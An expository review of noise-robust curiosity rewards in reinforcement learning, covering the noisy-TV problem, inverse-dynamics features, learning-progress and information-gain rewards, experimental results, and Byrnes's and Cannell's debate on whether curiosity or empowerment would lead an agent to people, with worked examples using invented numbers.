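# Whether curiosity that resists noise leads agents to meaningful structure

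## Curiosity rewards, the noisy television and three meanings of "meaningful"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that can act on its surroundings, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect over time.

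In most applications, an engineer writes the reward for a specific task, such as the score in a game or a number based on the agent's distance from a target. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call such a reward extrinsic because an expert supplies it for that task. An intrinsic reward is computed by the agent itself, for instance a reward for surprise. Surprise requires an expectation, so rewards of this kind usually depend on a world model, which is a learned predictor of what the agent will observe next, given its current observation and action. "Curiosity" is the common name for intrinsic rewards built on such a model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) distinguishes them from two other families, rewards for visiting rarely seen situations and rewards for gaining control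 over outcomes.

### Why sparse rewards led researchers to curiosity

An algorithm that learns from reward improves by comparing attempts that earned more with attempts that earned less, so it has nothing to learn from while every attempt earns zero. Researchers call rewards sparse when attempts rarely earn them. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that is supposed to learn to push a ball it cannot reach. It can reach a joystick that drives a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. If the reward depends on the ball's speed, nearly every random sequence of motor commands earns nothing, since most do not even touch the joystick. Random trying would take prohibitively long to produce a first success.

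Video games were the standard test. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, keys and traps, even an optimal player takes hundreds of steps between rewards. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game on which DQN, an early and influential deep reinforcement learning system, scored 0% of the human average.

The remedy is to add an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the sum as

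total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. The agent then gets feedback even where the task gives none. In the experiment that Oudeyer describes, the robot set its own goals and spent its time on those at which it was improving fastest. It played with its hand first, which led it to the joystick and then to the crane. Within a few hours it could move the ball, although the experimenters had not marked the ball out as important.

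### The noisy television

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, traces the idea to 1990 work on prediction-error curiosity, in which the intrinsic reward was proportional to the world model's error. That work assumed, "optimistically" in Schmidhuber's later judgement, that the model would improve wherever its error was high. A 1991 follow-up pointed out that some errors stay high because the environment is random or the model is too weak, so an agent can keep collecting reward from them without learning anything. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after the usual example of a television showing static. The television is a stochastic distractor, which is any source of unpredictable observations that is of no use to the agent.

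This remained a thought experiment for years, until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. It started in the room farthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned +1 and everything else earned zero. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. With prediction-error curiosity added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the set to a random channel.

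The television slowed learning drastically, but with enough training, the agent in some runs still ended up reaching the goal consistently. The evidence is narrow. It comes from a single maze, which the researchers designed because they had not observed the effect in their games, and the study's curves average only three runs by default.

One version of the agent made its predictions in features trained to capture what its own actions affect, which should in principle screen out a television that flickers by itself. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) point out in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* that this protection fails when the agent's own action causes the flicker, as it did here because the agent held the remote control. They ran the same maze with an intrinsic reward based on disagreement among several world models, which did about as well as prediction error without the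 television and better with it. Some distractors are less contrived. OpenAI mentions that game controllers are often made to repeat the previous action sometimes, to guard against memorised play, and that this makes the passage from one room to the next unpredictable.

A coin toss shows why the prediction error never goes away. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. In general, as Burda and colleagues explain, even an agent with a perfect world model gets an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, a measure of how unpredictable it is, so the agent seeks out whatever has the most entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) derives a matching result for a small environment with a random display. Rewards for surprise favour keeping the display on, however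 much weight the agent gives to the distant future, and even if it learns nothing about the world.

### Reducible uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty and five signals

The error that remains on the coin reflects irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which more data cannot remove. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from lack of experience and shrinks as data come in. An agent with an unfamiliar coin faces both. A few thousand tosses will roughly establish whether the coin is fair, but the agent still will not know how the next toss will land.

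Prediction error mixes the two together with other things. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of it: too little training data, randomness in what the model has to predict, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. Only error from too little data shows where more exploration would help. What counts as noise also depends partly on the learner, because a limited model can make errors that look very much like noise in a world that contains none. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Nothing about the keys is random, but predicting where each will end up is so hard that a curious robot could get stuck playing with them. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a short program can compute but a simple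 statistical learner cannot tell from random digits.

Five signals recur in this literature as intrinsic rewards:

- Prediction error is the gap between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed.
- A novelty bonus is a reward for unfamiliar observations, which random network distillation measures by how badly a trained network reproduces the output of a second, fixed and randomly initialised network.
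- Ensemble disagreement is the variance among the predictions of several world models, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience.
- Information gain is the change that a new observation makes in the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, compute it as a statistical distance between the beliefs before and after.
- Learning progress is the fall in the world model's error over time.

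After a long series of coin tosses, the models in an ensemble all predict about 0.5, so their disagreement is close to zero. The agent's belief about the coin barely changes, so information gain is also close to zero. The error stays at 0.25, so there is no learning progress. Only prediction error still rewards the agent for tossing.

Random network distillation is a harder case. The bonus for watching a coin flip fades because the two faces soon become familiar, but every frame of static is a new picture. OpenAI described the method as immune to the noisy-TV problem because the fixed network's output contains no randomness. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a contrary result from an environment in which some cells show freshly drawn random pixels. When the method received those pixels as input, the new images kept the bonus high exactly where there was nothing to learn. The two accounts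 are compatible because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, but static keeps producing new pictures.

Noise-robust curiosity covers intrinsic rewards, such as disagreement, information gain and learning progress, that are designed to fade on irreducible noise. Designing a reward to fade is easier than making it fade quickly. Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem, because most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data to reliably tell noise from novelty. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) also treats the problem as unsolved for agents that measure surprise in features they have learned themselves.

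### What "meaningful" can mean

With a perfect noise filter, a curious agent would attend to learnable structure, which is any regularity that its model can come to predict, whether or not it is useful. Schmidhuber compares an agent that sits in the dark with one that faces a screen of white noise. Darkness is completely predictable and static is completely unpredictable, so neither allows any further learning, and a reward for learning progress is zero in both places. If "meaningful" is taken in this first sense, as learnable, noise-robust curiosity finds meaningful structure because its designers built it to do so.

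People who hope that a curious agent will find meaningful things often mean something narrower by "meaningful". They may mean task-relevant structure, the regularities an agent must know to do a given task. In the nine-room maze, that is the layout of the rooms between start and goal. The look of the walls in a side room may be just as learnable, but it does not help the agent reach the goal. Which regularities are relevant depends on the task. Or they may mean socially relevant structure, the regularities in the behaviour, appearance and speech of other agents, above all people, such as where someone looks before reaching for a cup.

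The structure that a task requires and the structure that concerns other agents are both parts of learnable structure. A filter that removes noise keeps both, along with every other pattern a model could learn. The question is whether a reward that steers an agent towards learnable structure in general will also lead it to either of these parts.

The definitions of intrinsic motivation do not guarantee that curiosity will lead an agent to meaningful structure. Aubret and colleagues, following earlier work by Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest comes primarily from comparing information across stimuli, "independently of their semantics". By that definition, the reward does not depend on whether a pattern is a face or a patch of gravel. If the agent ends up at the face, the reason must be the statistics of faces, the agent's design, or what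 else the environment offers.

Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the tasks it meets. The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues gives this some support. They trained prediction-error agents on 48 Atari games without access to the score, and the agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games with one choice of features and in 70% with another. The researchers suggest that game designers arrange novelty so that it leads players through the game. If so, the result may not carry over to environments that weren't designed for a player. Even among the Atari games, curiosity worked badly in some, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In OpenAI's account of the same work, the Pong agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. The Bowling agent outscored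 agents trained on the score itself, which OpenAI explains by the scoreboard flashing in a hard-to-predict way after a strike, so that surprise coincided with points.

The best-known early evidence on social structure is the Playground Experiment, which Oudeyer also reviews. A four-legged robot, rewarded for learning progress, lay on a play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could bat, and an adult robot. After a period of aimless movement, it typically turned to the elephant, then to the hanging toy, and finally to vocalising at the adult robot. The experimenters had given it no special interest in its peer, so a general reward for learning did lead to social behaviour. However, they had programmed the adult to imitate the learner's sounds at a different pitch whenever the learner looked at it and vocalised, which made the peer's responses about as regular as a toy's.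 In the experiment with the ball and the joystick, by contrast, the learner could not control the second robot that moved about nearby, so a reward for progress in control gave it no reason to stay with that robot.

### A wall, a screen, some pebbles and a person

A small calculation makes the difference between the first meaning and the other two visible. All of its numbers are invented. An agent is in a room with a blank wall, a noisy screen, pebbles that lie in patterns, and a person. After n visits to any one of them, the world model's error on it is

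error = floor + drop × 0.5^n.

The floor is the irreducible part of the error, and the drop is the reducible part. Each visit removes half of the reducible error that remains. Learning progress on a visit is the error before the visit minus the error after it.

| | Floor | Drop | Error before any visit | Error after 1 visit | Error after 5 visits | Learning progress on the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
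| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy screen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pebble patterns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Person | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.4 |

Under prediction-error curiosity, the screen, the pebbles and the person all start with a reward of 1. After one visit to each, only the screen still yields 1, and it always will, so the agent stays there. Rewarding learning progress instead removes this problem, because the screen's reward is zero from the first visit. But the pebbles then yield a higher reward (0.5) than the person (0.4), because part of what the person does is unpredictable. That part counts as noise, so less remains to be learned.

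The preference is mild. After one visit to the pebbles, the next would bring a gain of only 0.25, so an agent that always takes the larger gain goes to the person second and then alternates between the two. If the screen is removed from the room, the prediction-error agent settles on the person, because its error there stays above 0.2 while its error on the pebbles falls towards zero. It stays with the person for the same reason it stayed at the screen, and a noise filter removes that attraction.

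Other invented numbers would reverse the ranking. If the reducible part of the error on the person shrank by a tenth per visit instead of a half, the first visit would bring progress of only 0.08. The pebbles would still come first, but after three visits their next gain would be 0.0625, and from then on the agent would spend most of its time on the person. In either version the order depends entirely on the shape of the error curves, so swapping the labels "pebbles" and "person" without changing the numbers would not affect the agent's movements.

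## Two ways to filter out noise and what each discards

The calculation for the invented room used given values for the agent's errors. A working agent must compute its errors from input such as a camera image, and its designers must decide which ones to reward. They can reward only errors about things the agent can influence, or only errors that are shrinking. Each filter removes static, but it also removes some of what people do.

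### Features that keep what the agent can control

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, start from leaves moving in a breeze, which trap an agent that predicts its camera image pixel by pixel just as a noisy television does. The researchers considered learning progress as a remedy, but in 2017 they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. Instead they sorted everything that can change the agent's observations into three groups:

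- things the agent can control;
- things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent;
- things it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves.

They wanted the agent to make its predictions in features that carry the first two groups and leave out the third.

Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, learns such features by having the agent guess its own actions. An encoder, written φ, turns each observation s into a list of numbers, the features. An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and guesses which action the agent took between them. The agent knows what it did, so nobody has to label the data. Training on these guesses shapes the encoder. A separate forward model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its squared error is the reward:

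intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

where η sets the scale.

Suppose the agent turns right in a corridor with a noisy screen on the wall. The door frames shift left between the images before and after the turn, and that shift reveals the action. The static changes too, but its changes don't depend on what the agent does, so they don't help predict the action, and training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. If the features leave out the static, it adds nothing to the forward model's error, and the agent gets no reward for watching the screen.

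Pathak and colleagues tested this in a version of the video game Doom, where the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. Reaching the vest earned +1 and ended the attempt. When white noise covered 40% of the agent's image, an agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise. Success at the task is a demanding measure, but the noise contained no pattern, so the experiment could not show how the inverse-dynamics agent would treat a pattern that was learnable but useless.

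### Why a remote control defeats these features

In the maze that Burda and colleagues built, the agent can press a button that switches a television to a random channel. A change of picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button. The encoder processes one image at a time, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the features of each image include some information about the picture on the screen. The forward model then has to predict that information, and its error never goes away because the channels are random.

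Hou and colleagues measured how noise affects exploration in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many a curious agent visited during training. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent visited 90.9% of them. They then added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Coverage fell to 12.8%, the lowest of the seven methods they compared.

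### Which people drop out of the features

The static on the wall does not help the inverse model infer what the agent has just done. Neither do the movements of a stranger across the room who reads, stands up and leaves without reacting to the agent. Training therefore does not push the encoder to represent either of them. Pathak and colleagues intended something like this. Their introduction lists moving shadows as distractors, along with other agents whose motion is hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goals.

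They wanted to keep other agents that can affect the learner, such as the driver of the vehicle. However, the inverse model is trained only to identify the learner's action, and an approaching vehicle does not reveal which way the learner has just turned. The vehicle becomes relevant to the model when it blocks the learner's path or pushes the learner aside. Burda and colleagues note as a potential weakness that the features may leave out important parts of the environment that the learner cannot immediately affect.

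In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill and dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying limited the agent to a small part of the game, which it soon found predictable, so it got more curiosity reward by staying alive. The encoder that produced the curiosity features served only to compute this reward. The policy had its own encoder, as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out, so the agent could learn to dodge enemies that its reward ignored. The result therefore does not show that the curiosity features included the enemies.

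*Sensorimotor World Models* uses the same kind of training for a different purpose. A model that predicts its own features can succeed trivially by making them all constant. Training it to infer actions from those features prevents this, because constant features contain no information about actions. The encoder is also part of the world model the agent later uses, so if the training leaves out a bystander, the bystander may be missing from the agent's model of the world as well as from its reward.

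Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, make the filtering stricter and more complete. Their algorithm predicts an action from the current observation and one several steps later, and it limits how much information the features can hold. Under their assumptions, the features keep everything needed to control the agent and nothing else. They give the example of a person walking down a city street, who would be overwhelmed by trying to model every shop, car and passer-by. In one of their three test settings, the agent explores a maze alongside other agents, which the features are meant to ignore.

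The longer gap between observations should help with people who respond. If someone answers a call after a few seconds, comparing images further apart can connect the answer with the call, while comparing successive images will not. However, the guarantee requires everything the agent influences to respond deterministically, and people do not. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a person who reacts unpredictably to the agent would resemble the television with the remote control. The reaction reveals the agent's action, so the features include it, but the forward model keeps failing to predict it. A person who ignores the agent would be left out of the features, like the leaves. Neither outcome depends on how much there is to learn about the person.

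### Learning Progress Monitoring step by step

Rewarding only errors that shrink avoids the question of who caused what. Hou and colleagues call their version Learning Progress Monitoring. It works as follows:

1. The agent's world model, here called the dynamics model, predicts the next observation. When the real observation arrives, the agent computes the mean squared error of the prediction and takes its logarithm.
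2. The agent stores the observation, the action and the log error in a queue of fixed size, which held 100 entries in the maze experiment.
3. A second network, the error model, learns from this queue what log error to expect for a given observation and action.
4. After every N steps, the agent retrains both networks. The queue holds errors from before the update, so the error model now estimates how well the previous dynamics model would have done.

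The reward compares the two versions of the dynamics model:

intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

The reward is zero until the queue is full. For static, the difference averages to zero, whether the static appears by itself or because the agent pressed a button.

The logarithm has a side effect. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so halving an error earns the same reward whether it falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. In the invented room, the error on the pebbles halved at each visit, and the error on the person fell towards a floor of 0.2. If the agent retrains once between visits, the two ways of measuring progress give these rewards (with natural logarithms):

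| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles, fall in error | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Person, fall in error | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pebbles, fall in log error | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Person, fall in log error | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The agent alternated between the pebbles and the person when its reward was the plain fall in error. If the reward is instead the fall in the logarithm of the error, an agent that always takes the larger gain never visits the person. The person's unpredictable behaviour keeps the error from falling below a fifth of its starting value, so the person can yield a total reward of at most about 1.6. The pebbles pass that total on the third visit. A real network's error on the pebbles would eventually stop falling, and the agent would then move on, but it would still be biased towards whatever it can predict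 most exactly.

This reward can also miss subjects where learning starts slowly. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, note that a network's error sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. While the error is flat, a reward based on its change is zero, just as it is for static. An agent can't tell from the reward whether the subject is hard or unlearnable, so it could leave before the drop.

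### The theorem linking progress to information gain

Hou and colleagues justify their reward by relating it to information gain about the dynamics model's parameters. They assume that the log probability of the data under any setting of the parameters equals −c × log(mean squared error) plus a constant, where c is positive. Three results follow:

- The reward is at least as large as the information gain divided by c.
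- If the information gain is zero, the reward is zero.
- If the reward is zero, so is the information gain, provided that parameter settings with different errors always give the data different probabilities.

The first result follows from two bounds. Under the assumption, the reward is 1/c times the difference between the log probability of the data under the fitted model and the average log probability under the agent's earlier beliefs. The fitted model explains the data at least as well as the updated beliefs do on average. By Jensen's inequality, the average log probability under the earlier beliefs is at most the log of the average probability, which is the log probability of the data overall. Substituting both bounds shows that the reward is at least the information gain divided by c.

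By itself, the inequality guarantees only a minimum reward for a given amount of information. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, because an experience with a larger reward could still carry less information than one with a smaller reward. The theorem also averages over possible settings of the parameters, while the error model in the algorithm averages over recent experience. A second theorem gives a reason for this average, since comparing the new model with a single earlier one can produce a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

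The assumption about probabilities is based on treating each observation as the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise, which is independent from one step to the next and equally strong everywhere. White noise on a screen fits this description quite well, but a person at a fork in the path doesn't. The person goes left or right and never straight ahead, which is the average of the two, and each step depends on the ones before. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to analyse how the theorems hold up without the assumption, and rely on experiments instead.

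Even where the assumption holds, the theorem does not distinguish information about pebbles from information about the way to a goal.

### How Learning Progress Monitoring did on digits, mazes and games

The simplest experiment involved no actions. The network received images of handwritten digits from MNIST and had to predict the next image. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The main comparison was with the method in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021). Its network also predicts how uncertain its prediction is, and the reward is the squared error minus that uncertainty. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. The uncertainty method took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the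 two kinds differently. A third method, which Hou and colleagues abbreviate to EDT, rewards observations unlike those already in memory, and it kept giving higher rewards to the random pairs. The experiment measured only the size of the reward, so it tests only the filter.

In the maze experiment, an agent guided only by its intrinsic reward explored three rooms with different textures and was scored on how many of 2,176 places it visited. One version had no noise, another had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and in a third, the agent's view was replaced by a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the agent visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the best result in each case. Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead with 1,276. Averaged over the three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring beat the next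 best method by 7.6%.

In this maze, the agent could only visit places, and every new place counted equally towards its score. The room textures were learnable, but going to look at them also raised the score, and no other pattern competed for the agent's time. Any reward that drew the agent away from the noise would therefore send it towards places that raised its score. The result shows that the agent does not waste time on static, but it does not show whether the agent would choose task-relevant structure over a rich but useless pattern.

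The Mountain Car results have the same limitation, since the score was again coverage. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least when the researchers added the noise control, falling from 76.5% to 67.0% of the bins, while ensemble disagreement fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. The gap of six percentage points under noise is smaller than the 14.6-point spread among the five runs of Learning Progress Monitoring. On this test, the method most robust to noise covered clearly fewer bins than the ensemble when there was no noise.

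On Atari, performance was measured by the game's own score, which the agent also received as an extrinsic reward alongside the intrinsic one. The researchers added two idle actions to each game, and in the noisy variants these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, Learning Progress Monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

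Game scores are closer to task relevance than places visited. But the agent was also trained on the score, so these experiments do not separate what it did out of curiosity from what it did for points. The games probably contain some learnable detail that does not affect the score, but the researchers did not add any or measure how much time the agents spent on it. In a further comparison, in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did about as well as Learning Progress Monitoring.

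### Noise the agent triggers itself, and tasks with keys and doors

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, published in May 2026, give the agent a remote control in five of their twelve environments and score most of those by what the agent accomplishes. Their reward, Conditional Information Gain, uses an ensemble of five predictors inside a learned world model. The agent plans by imagining sequences of 15 steps, and each imagined step earns

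reward = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps).

The first term is ordinary ensemble disagreement. The noise level comes from the ensemble's average error and reduces the weight of small disagreements. The overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already account for, so the agent gains little by planning to visit the same unfamiliar region repeatedly.

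Three of the tasks take place in grid worlds whose layout changes with every attempt. In the key-fetching task, the agent has to collect a key from a side room, return to the corridor, unlock a door and pick up an object behind it. In the room-traversal task, it has to pass through a chain of seven rooms with closed doors. In the object-interaction task, the key is inside a box and a ball blocks the door. The researchers counted the attempts in which the agent reached the goal, but never told the agent that there was one. In the noisy variants, the otherwise useless "drop" action gives the floor or an orb new random colours, so the agent can decide when the colours change but not what they will be.

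With this noise, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and three other methods fell to almost no successes on all three tasks. The remote-control argument predicts this failure for inverse-dynamics features. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore still succeeded regularly, and Conditional Information Gain did better on every task. Plan2Explore rewards the ensemble's disagreement at each step without the other two terms. Without noise, Conditional Information Gain had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore in room traversal. In object interaction, however, APT, which rewards observations far from the others in a batch, had about twice as many successes as Conditional Information Gain.

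These experiments also show that coverage can be a poor measure of success at a task, since an agent can visit many places without ever picking up the key. Joseph and colleagues measured how evenly each agent spread its visits over the grid. E3B, which rewards situations unlike those earlier in the same attempt, had the most even spread or close to it in five of six settings, yet it was among the least successful in all of them. The maze and Mountain Car experiments on Learning Progress Monitoring used coverage as the score, so they are weak evidence that its agents would have found the structure a task needs.

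The coloured floors were unpredictable, so they tested the filter only against noise. If the drop action had instead shown a long series of learnable patterns, the ensemble would have disagreed about each pattern until it learned to predict it, and both Plan2Explore and Conditional Information Gain would have rewarded the agent for dropping things again. The overlap term would have helped only if the patterns resembled each other.

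The closest thing to a learnable rival is a robot arm's own motion, in a task with three cubes that the researchers scored by the number of different cube arrangements. They observe that successive steps often move the robot instead of the cubes. The arm's motion is learnable but adds nothing to the score. Conditional Information Gain had its widest lead over the other methods on this task, so discounting repetition seems to get an agent past a repetitive rival. But the agent also needs to learn how the arm moves before it can move a cube, so time spent on the arm was not wasted as time spent on pebbles would be. In another task with the same kind of arm, the score was the number of objects in the scene (two buttons, a drawer, a window and a block) that the agent had used. Most methods covered these quickly, and Plan2Explore and random network distillation finished before Conditional Information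 Gain.

Blad and colleagues built an environment of learnable but pointless material, though without a task alongside it. They gave photographs fixed, arbitrary labels, so that a picture of a cat might always count as a dog, and let an agent choose which label's pictures to study next. Its reward measured how strongly each picture pushed the network's parameters in the directions they were already moving, which is another way to estimate learning progress. The agent started with the group whose error fell fastest and ended with the slowest. When the researchers regrouped the labels so that different groups became easy, the agent's order changed to match. Apart from one easy group that kept its original label, the labels were meaningless in every version, but the agent still studied them.

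## The argument that curiosity could settle on pebbles, clouds or Rule 110

The agent that Blad and colleagues trained on arbitrary labels had nothing useful to study instead. An agent in the real world would have a choice, but most of the patterns it could study would be no more useful to it than those labels. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI built on the same principles as the brain, suspects that curiosity alone would not lead such an agent to people.

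### Byrnes's argument and how firmly he holds it

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised January 2026), the third post in the series "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it, including the cortex, starts out producing random outputs and learns during the animal's lifetime. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives that the genome specifies, and it sends reward signals to the learning part. In an artificial agent, the reward function would supply those signals.

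Byrnes then lists what the reward function must contain for the agent to become generally intelligent: a curiosity drive, and a drive to attend to certain things such as people, language and technology. He includes the second drive because curiosity by itself would be "completely undirected". The agent might run Rule 110, a simple rule that generates intricate patterns, in its head for ever. Or it might find deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology.

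Byrnes offers this as a guess. Both drives have a question mark in his table, he is not sure that the attention drive is necessary, and each of the two scenarios begins with "maybe". He also thinks that an agent may need both drives only early in training. An agent that already knows a lot and wants to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this helps. An agent that knows nothing has not learned this yet, so the reward has to point it in the right direction. As evidence that the human brain does something like this, he cites research on newborns' attention to faces and speech.

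Byrnes had made the same argument to Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, in the comments on Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022). His examples there included trees and the shape and distribution of pebbles. He granted that human language is also endlessly complex and might attract a curious agent, but said it would be one candidate among many. Byrnes later reprinted Cannell's replies next to his own views in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022).

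In another thread, Byrnes explained why curiosity's success in video games did not reassure him. A Pac-Man player soon runs out of novelty and can find more only by getting further in the game. He predicted that curiosity would not have worked there if the game had thousands of absorbing side quests that did not affect the score. The real world has such side quests, and a person can find a lifetime's supply of them by closing their eyes and thinking about prime numbers. Yet children reliably learn language and culture rather than the finer patterns in the colouring of pebbles.

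Cannell could answer that speech offers more to learn than pebbles do. Byrnes doubts that a learner could tell. People who have spent years on a language know how much information speech carries, but a learner guided by its immediate gains doesn't have that hindsight. He thinks that early on, speech wouldn't stand out from pebbles, trees or ants enough to explain children's attention to it. The flat stretches in learning that Blad and colleagues describe make Byrnes's view more plausible.

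None of this is experimental evidence. A noise filter would not prevent the outcome Byrnes describes, but how likely that outcome is depends on how long such patterns stay rewarding and what else competes with them.

### Rule 110, row by row

Rule 110 is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change together in steps. A cell's new value depends on three current values: its left neighbour's, its own and its right neighbour's. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so eight entries define the whole system:

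| Left, own, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its name from the lower line, because 01101110 is the number 110 in binary.

Suppose a row contains a single 1 with zeros everywhere else. The cell with the 1 has a 0 on each side, so its combination is 010 and it stays 1. The combination for the cell on its left is 001, so that cell becomes 1. The cell on its right has 100 and stays 0. Repeating this for every cell gives the following rows, with the original 1 at the right-hand edge:

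```
start    00000001
step 1   00000011
step 2   00000111
step 3   00001101
step 4   00011111
step 5   00110001
step 6   01110011
step 7   11010111
```

At step 3, the middle of three neighbouring 1s becomes a 0, because the rule turns 111 into 0. After that, the rows get steadily harder to guess by eye. On a longer row, small patterns called gliders travel sideways and change when they collide.

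Rule 110 is also capable of universal computation, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any calculation a computer program can. Therefore, no procedure can answer every question about what a starting row will eventually lead to, just as no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. The system is fully deterministic, so it contains no irreducible uncertainty for a noise filter to remove, and an agent could run it without observing anything.

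### Empowerment as a way to point an agent at the world

Cannell agreed that pure curiosity has trouble with cases like Rule 110. His remedy was another general drive, empowerment, which he considered a better signal for learning how to act and apparently immune to the problem. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) defines empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, prefers a version that measures influence on the future state of the world:

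empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing the actions A,

where S is the state of the world some number of steps later. I(A; S) is the mutual information, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about S that disappear for someone who learns A. If every sequence of actions always has the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent in a dead end that can reach only 4 places has 2 bits, while an agent in the middle of a room that can reach 32 places has 5.

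Cannell lists simulated agents that learned useful behaviour from approximations of this quantity. They moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, blocked lava and escaped predators. When other agents are present, much of what an agent can bring about depends on them, so he expects agents to become interested in influence and social status without a special drive.

Rewarding empowerment addresses two of Byrnes's examples, clouds and Rule 110. An agent cannot affect the clouds, so watching them gives it no empowerment. Simulating Rule 110 in its own memory gives it none either, provided that its designers do not count that memory as part of the world's state.

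An agent that maximises empowerment could prefer pebbles to a person, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent has eight possible actions and looks ten steps ahead. It can choose between 8^10 sequences of actions, so its empowerment cannot exceed 10 × 3 = 30 bits, whatever is in the room. If the room contains a tray of pebbles in which every sequence leaves a different arrangement, the tray alone provides all 30 bits. Now suppose the room instead contains a person to whom the agent can make eight different requests, each with its own lasting result. If the person visibly ignores half of the requests at random, the agent gets only 15 bits. The person provides less empowerment because they are less predictable, which is much the same reason that learning progress favoured the pebbles in the invented room.

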